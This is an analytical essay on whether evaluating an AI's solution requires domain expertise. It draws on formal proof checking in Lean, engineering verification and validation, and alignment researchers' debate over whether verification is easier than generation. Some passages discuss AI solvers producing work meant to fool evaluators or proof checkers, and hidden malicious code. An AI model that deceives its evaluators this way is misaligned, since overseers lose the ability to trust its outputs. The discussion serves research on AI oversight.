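# Whether judging an AI's solution requires expertise in the problem's domain

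## What judging a solution involves

Judging a solution means deciding whether it solves the problem posed. Teachers do this when they mark homework, referees when they review a paper, and customers when they receive a program they ordered. The judge has usually known the field. For a long time there was little reason to ask whether that was necessary, because experts produced most of the difficult solutions and other experts were available to read them.

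AI systems have upset that arrangement. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced an AI-generated, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that went unproved for more than three centuries, until the 1990s. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the proof is 13 million lines long and took 11 days to produce. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take five months. Whether an outsider can still judge such work depends on which part of the judging is meant.

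### From problem to verdict

People begin with an *intended problem*, which is what they want settled or built, whether or not they have written it down correctly. They then write a *statement*, the words or symbols that define what counts as a solution. Engineers call this a *specification*. A human or machine solver offers a solution, and an *evaluator*, who may be a person, a group or another system, checks it and gives a verdict.

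Judging a solution involves *verification*, which checks whether the solution meets the problem statement, and *validation*, which checks whether the statement captures the intended problem. Validation also includes comparing the finished result with what people originally wanted. Even flawless verification can lead to a wrong verdict if the statement is not *faithful*, meaning that it is weaker or stronger than the intended problem, or about something else.

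The terms "verification" and "validation" come from engineering. The best-known statement of the contrast is in the software engineer Barry Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes. In validation, an engineer asks "am I building the right product?" and in verification, "am I building the product right?" The textbook then blurs this distinction by describing verification as satisfying the customer's intent. A program can match its specification exactly and still disappoint the customer, if whoever wrote the specification misunderstood what the customer wanted.

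In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) describe verification as comparing two descriptions, such as a design and the code that implements it. Validation compares a description with actual needs, which they say always takes human judgment and leaves room for misunderstanding and disagreement. The systems engineers Snoderly and Faisandier write in *System Verification* that a verification result is generally yes or no, whereas validation may call for deciding how good is good enough. According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, verification checks the product against each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation checks whether it does its job in the environment where people will use it.

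Verification and validation are harder to separate in practice. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) observed that software practitioners no longer tried to sort their activities into the two categories and ran them as a single effort. That is a sensible way to organize a project, but the distinction still matters for deciding what an evaluator has to know, because different people often have the knowledge each task requires. For example, an engineer can verify a braking system against its specification without ever meeting a driver, while a driver who knows what brakes are for may be unable to read the specification.

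Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, thought engineers were responsible for helping to develop appropriate specifications, as well as for turning any specifications they were given into a correct program.

### The number 8051

A small arithmetic problem illustrates the whole process of judging a solution. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a high-school contest from around 1960 that gave students five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. They had to find two whole numbers above 1 with that product.

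The slow way to factor 8051 is to divide it by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one goes in evenly, which takes 23 divisions. Pomerance suspected a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, and started dividing too late to solve the problem. The trick is to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

Anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 = 8051, since 83 × 100 is 8300 and subtracting 83 × 3 = 249 gives 8051. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the solver found the two numbers or have any opinion of the solver. A lucky guess would pass, and it should, because the problem asked only for two numbers with this product.

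Suppose the asker had wanted *all* the ways of writing 8051 as a product of whole numbers above 1, and the solver again answered "83 and 97". Multiplying would confirm that pair but wouldn't rule out others. Lenstra notes, for example, that 105 equals both 7 × 15 and 5 × 21, so a solver who offered only 7 and 15 would have solved the original kind of problem but not this one. To know that the answer for 8051 is complete, the evaluator needs two more facts. One is that 83 and 97 are both prime, which the evaluator can check by dividing each by 2, 3, 5 and 7, since 11² exceeds both numbers. The other is the theorem that every positive integer is a product of primes in only one way, which Montgomery states at the outset of *A Survey of Modern Integer Factorization Algorithms*. Without these facts, the evaluator can confirm that the pair is correct but not that the list is complete.

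Or suppose that 8051 was only an example and the asker wanted a general method. Then "83 and 97" is no solution at all. The trick with the squares might be, depending on what "general" meant. Pomerance points out that every odd composite number is a difference of two squares, by the identity

ab = (½(a + b))² − (½(a − b))²

so a patient search for the squares always succeeds in the end. If the asker wanted a method that always works on such numbers, the evaluator can confirm it with school algebra. If the asker wanted a *fast* one, the trick fails. It is quick only when the number has a divisor close to its square root, as 8051 does and few numbers do, and at its worst it is far slower than plain division.

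*Integer factorization* (Bernstein, 2006) lists other things the asker might have left open: whether the method must find every prime factor or just one, and whether it must handle every number or may give up when the prime factors are large. These details matter because a method that tries only 2, 3 and 5 as divisors will find a prime factor of more than 70% of all whole numbers. An evaluator who tested it on random numbers without knowing this could easily be impressed.

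A method's speed is harder still to judge. Pomerance estimates that one family of factoring methods needs about exp(√(2 log *n* log log *n*)) steps to factor a number *n*, but says that this is a conjecture. The argument for it assumes that certain numbers the method generates behave as if they were random. The factors such a method produces are as easy to check as 83 and 97 were, but checking the claim about its speed takes an expert in number theory, and in 1996 the experts did not have a proof.

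### Finding, checking and stating

"Expertise" in a subject usually means a combination of abilities, and the contest problem separates three of them: finding a solution, checking one, and stating the problem. The young Pomerance failed to find a solution in five minutes, but everybody in the room could have checked one. (A mathematical theory addresses how widely this gap between finding and checking holds.) Whoever set the contest had to state the problem, a task that is easy to overlook because it was done well.

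The instruction "factor 8051" is ambiguous, since it could mean finding any two factors or breaking the number down completely. This did no harm because 8051 is a product of exactly two primes, and for such numbers, as Bernstein notes, finding one factor is just as difficult as finding the complete factorization. If the number had been 105, students could have handed in different answers and argued about the marks. Seeing that the two readings agree for 8051 takes some knowledge of factoring.

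Stating a problem exactly tends to require more training than stating it roughly. Boehm's 1979 survey of software practice compared specifications in ordinary language with specifications in precise mathematical form. The ordinary kind takes virtually no training to write or read, but its ambiguity generally leads to serious trouble. The mathematical kind removes virtually all of the ambiguity but takes much more expertise to write and read. This is a problem for an outsider who hopes to judge a solution, because a more precise statement makes verification more mechanical but leaves fewer people able to tell whether the statement describes what they wanted.

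### What a proof assistant does

Verification is most mechanical in a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. A correct proof about a computer program covers every possible input, whereas a program can pass a million tests and fail the next. Testing even a one-line function that adds two 32-bit numbers on every possible input would take 2⁶⁴ tests, or about 585 years at a billion tests a second. (Pezzè and Young use this example but give 30,000 years, apparently because they miscalculated the power of two.)

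In Lean, a theorem has two parts, the statement and the proof. De Moura (2026) illustrates them in *Lean* with the claim that 3 is odd. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*. This definition makes "3 is odd" a *formal statement*, one precise enough for a computer to check solutions against it. The proof consists of a suitable *k*, namely 1, and the calculation that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3. If someone offers *k* = 2 instead, the calculation gives 5 and Lean rejects the proof. Proofs of serious theorems are far longer, but they break down into steps that a machine can check in the same way.

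In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. Hardly anyone writes out a full proof by hand in the form the kernel needs. People, and increasingly AI systems, use programs called tactics, which search for the steps and assemble them. Some tactics are very complicated, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust them, because a tactic must produce a finished proof, which the kernel then checks. The kernel's check is also the same whether an AI found its proof by insight or by blind trial. Several independently written kernels exist, so an evaluator who doubts one can run another.

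When a mathematician says that a Lean proof "compiles", they mean roughly that the statement follows from Lean's basic axioms, given the definitions it uses. For this to hold, the build must include the file containing the main theorem, and the proof must use only the standard axioms. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to check both. Lean itself can also have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits found one, since patched, that let a few lines of nonsense pass as a proof of Fermat's theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

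How much care a proof's evaluator should take depends on who wrote the proof. The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts to mislead the checker. To guard against misleading attempts, it recommends that the evaluator personally write the theorem's statement in a trusted environment and then run a tool called comparator, which replays the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves the evaluator's statement rather than a similar-looking one. One version of the manual reserves this procedure for proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions. A later version adds "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose aims differ from its users'.

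All of this is verification, so if the definition of "odd" contained a mistake, Lean would check proofs about the mistaken definition just as strictly. De Moura's own showcase example has a similar gap, though a harmless one. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a library for compressing files, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, at every compression level and for any file under about a gigabyte. That is far more than testing could establish. But the theorem would also hold for a pair of programs that simply return the file unchanged, and a user also wants the file to get smaller. The converted library had also passed zlib's test suite, so there is no reason to suspect that it leaves files unchanged, but the theorem alone doesn't rule that out.

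De Moura expects AI to write the proofs and the code and even draft the specifications, but thinks a human will still need to read a specification and confirm "yes, this is what I meant." The specification can be much shorter than the work it covers. In another of de Moura's examples, a person wrote three lines of simple, slow code, and an AI returned 70 lines containing an optimized version and a proof that the two always give the same result.

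Fermat's Last Theorem is about as easy a case as there could be for a reader without expertise. It says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number above 2, and a teenager can compare that sentence with its formal version, whatever the 13 million lines below it contain. Most research mathematics is harder to judge. Lean's mathematical library holds over 100,000 definitions, by Hales's count, many of them built on others. A reader who doesn't know the field may be unable to tell whether a theorem that uses them is the one somebody wanted, or whether it is worth having. Lean doesn't help anyone judge a theorem's worth. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will readily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

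## Why a problem must be stated before a solution can be judged

The worry that a proved theorem may not be the one somebody wanted has counterparts outside mathematics, and it can take the form of an argument:

1. To judge whether something solves a problem, an evaluator needs a criterion, meaning some way to separate solutions from everything else.
2. The criterion comes from a statement of the problem.
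3. Writing a faithful statement, or recognizing one, takes knowledge of the problem's domain.
4. So a sound verdict draws on somebody's knowledge of the domain.

Somebody needs domain knowledge to state a problem, but it does not follow that the evaluator must be an expert. The knowledge could belong to whoever wrote the statement, and it could fall well short of expertise. In the contest over 8051, the organizers had to know something about factoring, but a marker only had to multiply. The stronger conclusion also requires that nobody can use a criterion properly without the knowledge that went into it. The contest shows that people sometimes can, but how often they can remains an open question.

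### Recognizing what one does not know

Plato's *Meno* contains an ancient version of this worry (quoted here from W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Meno has given many speeches about virtue, but after Socrates questions him, he can no longer say what virtue is. When Socrates proposes that they look into it together, Meno asks how Socrates can look for a thing when he knows nothing at all of its nature. And if Socrates happened to find virtue, Meno adds, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates restates this as a dilemma. People can't inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to inquire about.

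Socrates' version drops Meno's last question, the one that matters for judging. *Meno's Paradox*, a philosophy handout from Fordham University, illustrates it with the word "chiliagon". Someone who has no idea what a chiliagon is can't choose between "a polygon of one thousand angles" and "a polygon of one thousand and one angles", so being given the right answer wouldn't help them.

The dilemma applies only to someone who knows nothing about what they are looking for. A student who sets out to factor 8051 doesn't know the factors, but does know that they must multiply to 8051, which is enough to search for them and to recognize them. In *The Possibility of Inquiry*, Fine (2014) takes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief to be the key to Plato's own solution. For an evaluator, true belief is often enough. Someone who has heard from a geometry teacher that a chiliagon has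 a thousand angles can reject a polygon with a different number by counting, without understanding any more geometry. Meno's question is therefore a good reason to think that an evaluator needs a criterion, but the evaluator can get that criterion from someone else.

### Where the criterion comes from

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon lists six features of a "well structured" problem in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanizable way of applying it. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets this condition if there is a mechanical proof checker.

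Designing a house does not meet this criterion. The client mentions a budget and the size of the family or the number of rooms. Simon's architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Further conversation adds some details but leaves the goals quite incomplete. The architect supplies the rest while designing, from memory and from handbooks. When thinking about the heating, for example, the architect considers the indoor temperature the system must maintain, the coldest weather to expect and the rate at which the walls lose heat. Simon remarks that the more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to provide the constraints.

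The expert therefore writes much of the criterion by which the client will judge the work, and parts of it may never be written. Simon warns that some requirements can go unconsidered because nothing in the design process brought them to mind, and that the finished design may violate others that it met at an earlier stage. A client who checks every item on the agreed list will miss both kinds of fault, and the architect may miss them too. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though presumably he did not intend them to.

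In Simon's view, nearly every problem starts out ill structured and becomes well structured only as people prepare it for a solver. Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell had already argued that solving a stated problem is real work too. Otherwise, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, since the later ones would need no new statement. Simon granted that much of the effort goes into giving problems their structure, but his main purpose was to argue that AI programs could handle ill-structured problems without any new kind of process. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, revisited this claim after four decades of further research and supported it, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured. If Simon and Reed are right, a machine could supply the knowledge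 that goes into stating a problem.

Even an exact problem statement may not provide a criterion anyone can use. Simon's example is chess. The best move is well defined in principle, because one could follow every possible continuation to the end of the game. In practice there are too many to follow, so a chess program maximizes an approximate score instead, and the move with the highest score can still lose. An evaluator who relies on the score is using a substitute for the original problem statement, and judging how good that substitute is takes some knowledge of chess.

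Other problems are hard to state because people want different things. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that this is normal in social policy, whose problems they called "wicked" because nobody can describe them definitively. They wrote that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so policies can't be meaningfully correct or false.

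Suppose a town builds a bypass, and a traffic engineer estimates that it saves each driver six minutes. Whether the bypass has solved the town's traffic problem depends on whether that problem was delay, noise or the decline of the shops, so residents who disagree about the problem will judge the same road differently. More engineering knowledge won't settle their disagreement, because stating the problem requires deciding what to care about. Rittel and Webber's conclusion seems too strong for social policy as a whole, since a vaccination campaign that vaccinates nobody has failed by anyone's standard. But where they are right, an expert can only say how well a policy solves the problem as one group states it, and is no better placed than anyone else to give a single overall verdict.

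### How knowledge changes the reading of a problem

The claim that stating a problem faithfully takes domain knowledge has some indirect experimental support. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by similarity of solution, without using pencil and paper. Both sets of students made between eight and nine groups on average, but the PhD students took longer at first, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

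The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that could be solved with the same physical law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. The two sets of students had only five of 20 categories in common.

Chi and her colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. One novice put two of them under "Conservation of Energy" because their wording was about energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum.

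A mistake like that could easily spoil a verdict. Suppose a 1 kg lump of clay moving at 2 meters per second hits an identical lump at rest and sticks to it. The total momentum stays the same, so the combined lump moves off at 1 meter per second. An evaluator who thinks that the energy of motion stays the same will expect √2, or about 1.4 meters per second, and mark the correct answer wrong. (The collision turns the missing energy mostly into heat.)

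This experiment should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. First, the students only had to see how to solve a problem, which is different from seeing whether its statement captures what somebody wanted. Second, Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, found a much less clear contrast when they gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. In the calculus-based course, the better sorters overlapped heavily with physics graduate students. The 2016 study was not an exact replication because only seven of the original problems were still available.

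*An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports that an earlier researcher, Veldhuis, could tell experts from novices by the surface features in their groupings only when the problem sets were designed around the intended features. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) reports that experts mostly judged by underlying principles but did clearly worse when surface features were misleading.

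It seems that knowledge affects what people see in a problem, but by degrees, and that some students get much of the benefit from a single course. At least one AI model has the skill too. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking 60 questions from old physics exams to sort, and the model grouped them by method of solution.

### Seven red lines

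The alignment researcher John Wentworth comes close to defending the stronger conclusion, that evaluators must be experts themselves. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy sketch, "The Expert", in which a client orders seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that neither he nor anyone else can draw them, and the client concludes that drawing them is possible in principle.

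On a flat sheet, two lines perpendicular to a third are parallel to each other, so three lines cannot be mutually perpendicular. Seven mutually perpendicular lines would need at least seven dimensions. Green ink also cannot produce red lines.

Wentworth argues that a client's ignorance limits what any expert can do for them. With luck, the expert works out what the client really needs, ignores the incoherent parts of the order and does something sensible. Otherwise, the expert may deliver something that looks right to the client and hide its flaws. The two may also wrongly believe that they have understood each other, or a well-meaning expert may discard the nonsense and guess the client's preferences incorrectly. In any of these three failures, the client may still accept the work.

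Wentworth's more realistic example involves a language model. Somebody asks the model whether people will be happy with the results of the action it just proposed. The model merely produces text that would be likely to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and reports, correctly, that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The boss concludes that they can trust the answer. The colleague's check was sound, but "not deceptive" was the wrong criterion, because the text had no particular connection with whether people would be happy. Wentworth thinks that at least 30% of the people who hope to hand alignment research to AI would notice this particular mistake, and expects real ones to be subtler. (Whether the argument holds for alignment research is a question for a later section.)

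The usual way to fix bad work is to see what goes wrong and correct it, which requires somebody to notice the failure. A homeowner with a leaking roof can call the roofer back until the leak stops, but a client who believes the drawing is fine has no reason to complain. Wentworth infers that repeated attempts can't solve the problem at all, but this is true only while the failure stays hidden. Many failures that nobody notices at delivery become obvious later, as when a new roof leaks in the first storm, and iteration can start then. The worrying cases are those in which the failure never becomes visible, or becomes visible only by causing damage that can't be repaired.

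Wentworth says a better design can sometimes protect ignorant clients from their own mistakes. One example is a story, possibly about the B-52 bomber, of a plane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever solved the problem. In the language-model example, a less chat-like interface might remind users that the output need not match reality.

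Wentworth sees two limits to this approach. A label won't convey an idea that the user can grasp only after learning several others. More seriously, the designer has to know which mistakes to guard against. Someone had to understand why pilots were retracting their landing gear before anyone could think of the rubber wheel. A good interface thus moves the need for expertise from the user to the designer. This is very useful when one designer serves thousands of users.

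Wentworth would prefer that the client learn more about the subject. The client needn't become a full expert, because Wentworth thinks a client who knows somewhat more usually does somewhat better. A boss who had thought about ways AI can go wrong besides deception would be more likely, though not certain, to catch the error. Wentworth concedes that people sometimes know just enough to hurt themselves, but blames most of that on overconfidence.

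This is plausible, but Wentworth offers no measurements, and the sketch suggests that the benefit need not grow smoothly. One lesson in school geometry would show the client that the order for seven lines is impossible, while no amount of studying inks would. Knowledge helps only if it concerns the part of the problem statement that is wrong, and a client may not know which part that is.

### Delegating without the expertise

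An obvious objection to Wentworth is that people routinely delegate work they could not do themselves. Patients have their hips replaced, and company directors who have never written code buy payroll software. Most of this delegation goes well, which would not be the case if an evaluator had to be an expert.

One possible reply is that such purchases tend to be standardized. The buyer of a simple will gets nearly the same document as thousands of other people, and lawyers settled long ago what it should contain. An app made to order for a small business is riskier, because the business's owner may be unable to say what the app should do or to tell a competent programmer from a poor one. This reply explains a good deal, but it is incompatible with the stronger conclusion, because the buyer of the will gets a good one without being an expert. The weaker conclusion still holds, since somebody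 had to know what a will must contain.

A reviewer commenting under Wentworth's essay makes the more general objection that validating an idea is easier than coming up with it, though how far this is true is disputed. If it were mostly false, the reviewer argues, marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work, and someone who had solved a hard problem could not convince the relevant people any better than someone who had not. This is a good argument against the view that a judge must be able to do the work, but a weaker one against the view that a judge must know the field, because the "relevant people" are often specialists themselves. The reviewer concedes that an arbitrary amateur might get nothing from an arbitrary expert.

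Evaluators can also borrow a criterion or have others assemble one for them. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's 1920s description of how the British navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and an assistant outlined the speed, range, offensive power and armor they wanted. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes, electrical equipment, signals and navigation then added their own requirements and met to work out compromises where these conflicted. About fourteen departments worked on the final details before the design went to the Board for approval.

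Nobody on the Board needed to master all fourteen subjects, and quite possibly nobody in the navy had. If a sound verdict required one evaluator who was expert in all of them, no verdict on a battleship could have been sound. The example therefore refutes the stronger conclusion, at least for large projects. It does not refute the weaker one, because the criterion consisted almost entirely of specialists' knowledge. The Board still had to draw on the right specialists, and recognizing experts is itself a problem.

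The strongest objection to the weaker conclusion is that people can recognize some needs without any theory. A patient who wants a toothache to stop can judge the treatment by whether the pain has gone, which requires neither a statement of the problem nor knowledge of dentistry. Counting the patient's experience of the pain as domain knowledge would save the argument, but the conclusion would then mean little more than that evaluators have to know something. It is better to admit the exception, but it is limited. A toothache can also stop because the nerve has died, so the absence of pain doesn't show that the tooth is healthy. If the patient wants a healthy tooth and not just relief from pain, someone has to say what a healthy tooth is.

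### Statements that change during the work

All of this may give the impression that people finish the statement first and then begin to look for a solution. Mathematicians often don't work like that. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, uses an imaginary classroom discussion to retell the history of a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in their numbers of corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*):

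*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The proof that Lakatos discusses is Augustin-Louis Cauchy's, from 1811. Cauchy imagined the polyhedron as hollow and made of thin rubber, then cut out one face and stretched the rest flat. Removing a face lowers *V* − *E* + *F* by 1, so he had to show that the total for the flat network is 1. He drew diagonals until every region was a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. He then removed the triangles one at a time, working inward from the boundary in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the flat network does too.

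Simon Lhuilier published a counterexample almost at once, in 1812–13. He got the idea from a friend's collection of crystals, some of which had another crystal inside. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many corners, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the total is 4.

In Lakatos's classroom, one pupil protests that a proposed counterexample to Euler's formula isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface rather than a solid. Another pupil then joins two triangular pyramids along a single edge. The result is one connected surface, but its vertices minus edges plus faces equal 6 − 11 + 8 = 3, while the formula gives 2. The first pupil now requires that exactly two faces meet at every edge, and adds a condition to exclude pyramids that touch only at a corner.

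A less arbitrary way to repair the statement is to find where the proof breaks down. The proof fails for the hollow cube at the first step, because the surface cannot be stretched flat after one face is removed. That step works for polyhedra whose surface can be deformed into a sphere, so the theorem should include this condition. Lakatos called such an idea a "proof-generated concept". In a passage quoted in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), he recommends checking whether the same concept appears in the proofs of other theorems, since it may prove to be of basic importance. According to Lakatos, Cauchy could not imagine a polyhedron that was not like a sphere in this sense, so he could hardly have written the condition down beforehand.

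People do not always state a problem before they start solving it, but it must be stated before anyone can judge a solution. Whether Cauchy's argument is a solution depends on which theorem it is supposed to prove, so the question has no answer until someone defines "polyhedron". Defining it took more knowledge of geometry than Euler's original sentence did, and expertise did not guarantee success. In 1890, more than 75 years after Lhuilier's hollow cube, the mathematician Ernest de Jonquières still insisted that Cauchy had proved the formula for all polyhedra.

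One of the pupils in the dialogue sarcastically suggests ending the dispute by defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. A nineteenth-century author, R. Baltzer, had seriously suggested much the same thing. Under this definition, the theorem that every polyhedron satisfies the equation could have no counterexamples. Its proof would be one line long and would pass any proof checker. An evaluator would have to know what people had wanted to learn about polyhedra to see that the proof settles nothing.

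## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

Even with a good statement of the problem, the evaluator still has to compare the solution with it. Many AI researchers expect this to take far less effort than producing the solution did, and they usually summarize the idea as "evaluation is easier than generation" or "verification is easier than generation". *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives an extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes together and asks for them back, checking an answer takes a split second but finding one is practically impossible, a difference that internet security depends on.

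The claim that checking an answer is easier than finding it has an exact version in the theory of computation and a looser version about judging papers, products and employees. Evidence for one version isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

### What NP takes for granted

A school has to fit 40 exams into 10 time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to assign the slots, so nobody can try them all. But a program can check a proposed timetable by comparing the time slots of each student's exams. With 500 students taking five exams each, it has to compare 5,000 pairs.

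Computer scientists describe a problem like this with a relation *R*(*x*, *w*). Here *x* is the problem (the enrollment lists and the number of slots) and *w* is a proposed solution (a timetable). *R*(*x*, *w*) is true exactly when *w* solves *x*. A program must be able to compute *R* quickly, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of *x*, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions of the form "is there a *w*, not too long, for which *R*(*x*, *w*) is true?" The checker runs *R*, which in the contest over 8051 would multiply the two numbers and compare the product with 8051.

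P is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without being given a *w*. Every question in P is also in NP. The conjecture that the two classes differ, P ≠ NP, means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but that no quick method can find in every case. If the conjecture is true, exam timetabling is one of these problems. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that most computer scientists believe it.

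This is encouraging for an evaluator without expertise, because running *R* takes none. But the definition of NP takes *R* as given, regardless of who wrote it or whether it captures what anybody wanted. If the school forgot to forbid four exams in one day, the program will accept a timetable that gives some students four.

For problems in NP, only a yes answer is guaranteed to have a short proof. A timetable can prove that the exams fit into ten slots, but no timetable can prove that they don't, and there may be no short proof of any other kind. Saying that a program has no bugs, or that nobody could build a better refrigerator for the money, is likewise a claim that something doesn't exist.

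### Programs that stop

Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into P ≠ NP. Solutions to NP problems are easy to check by definition, so the conjecture compares checking with finding only where checking is easy to begin with. (Even there the gap isn't universal, since NP also contains simple problems like addition.)

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, or eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do. Deciding whether somebody else's program halts can be extremely hard, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do it correctly in every case. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one takes perhaps ten lines to write. An evaluator in 1990 would have had to settle the theorem to say whether that program halts.

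One commenter replied that the requester need not accept such a program. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.000001 inches, you can say "could you make it taller?" instead of buying a better ruler. Similarly, the requester can return the Fermat program and ask for one that more obviously halts. Another commenter thought the real problem was that the solver offered no proof. The requester can demand one and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

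In a tidier example from the discussion, it is easy to make a large number by multiplying two primes, but hard for someone else to confirm that the number has exactly two prime factors. Asking for proof works perfectly here, because whoever made the number knows the two primes and can provide them.

The reply seems correct but incomplete. A requester who insists on checkable work will lose some good solutions, but this may be acceptable. Discussing his *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike says that when an AI produces the proposals, wrongly rejecting good ones matters much less than accepting bad ones, because more computing power will produce more proposals.

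However, sending work back helps only when the evaluator notices that they can't judge it. Wentworth replied that a solver may be searching for work that fools the evaluator, who will then see no reason to send it back. He thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure. His opponent pointed out that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody has found it, and asked for an example of one that isn't. Wentworth said people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. The opponent answered that watching an attack succeed can show that a hole is real. The opponent had also looked at entries to the Underhanded C contest, where programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

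The contest partly addresses Wentworth's worry about unnoticed examples, because the programmers know what they hid and can reveal it. But it supports only the claim that people can confirm a flaw. Another commenter asked what happens if an AI keeps pointing out bugs and people keep fixing them. Each round improves the program, but no round shows that all the bugs are gone, because that claim doesn't give people something specific to check, as a report of a bug does.

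### Choosing a refrigerator

In the comments on Wentworth's later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), somebody asked whether he expected advanced AI to solve problems outside NP. He answered that most real-world problems are outside NP, and gave the example of buying a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his long-term values, but he has no idea how to write down a test that a refrigerator would pass if and only if it was the best one. A perfect simulation of himself wouldn't help, because neither what he says he values nor what he chooses exactly matches his long-term values. A mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best wouldn't help either, because he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were right.

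Another commenter objected that this confuses two meanings of "problem". One example is counting how many of the 10⁴⁰ exam timetables are valid. Computer scientists generally believe that there is no quick way to check a claimed total, but anybody can describe a slow way to find it, which is to try every timetable and count the ones that work. There isn't even a slow way to choose the best refrigerator. If Wentworth could write down an evaluation function *f* that scored each refrigerator, and could compute it quickly, choosing would be easy. In a shop with 60 models, he would do 60 calculations and buy the model with the highest score.

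The commenter has the stronger argument. Wentworth lacks *f*, and a faster computer won't supply it. His example is a good one, but it illustrates the difficulty of stating a problem, which complexity theory doesn't address. That difficulty is also a matter of degree, since most buyers can write down part of *f*, such as the width of the gap in the kitchen and their budget. They may not think to include noise unless they have lived with a loud refrigerator.

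### Easier, or easy enough?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the looser version of the slogan. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of points replying to the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he writes that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." Christiano says he states most of the points without argument, but examples are easy to find. Einstein took years to develop general relativity, while a competent physics student can confirm that it accounts for the orbit of Mercury.

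Leike argues that spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and that comparing smartphones is much easier than building one. Employers also spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Leike thinks that if these assessments had no benefit, firms that did them would lose out to firms that didn't.

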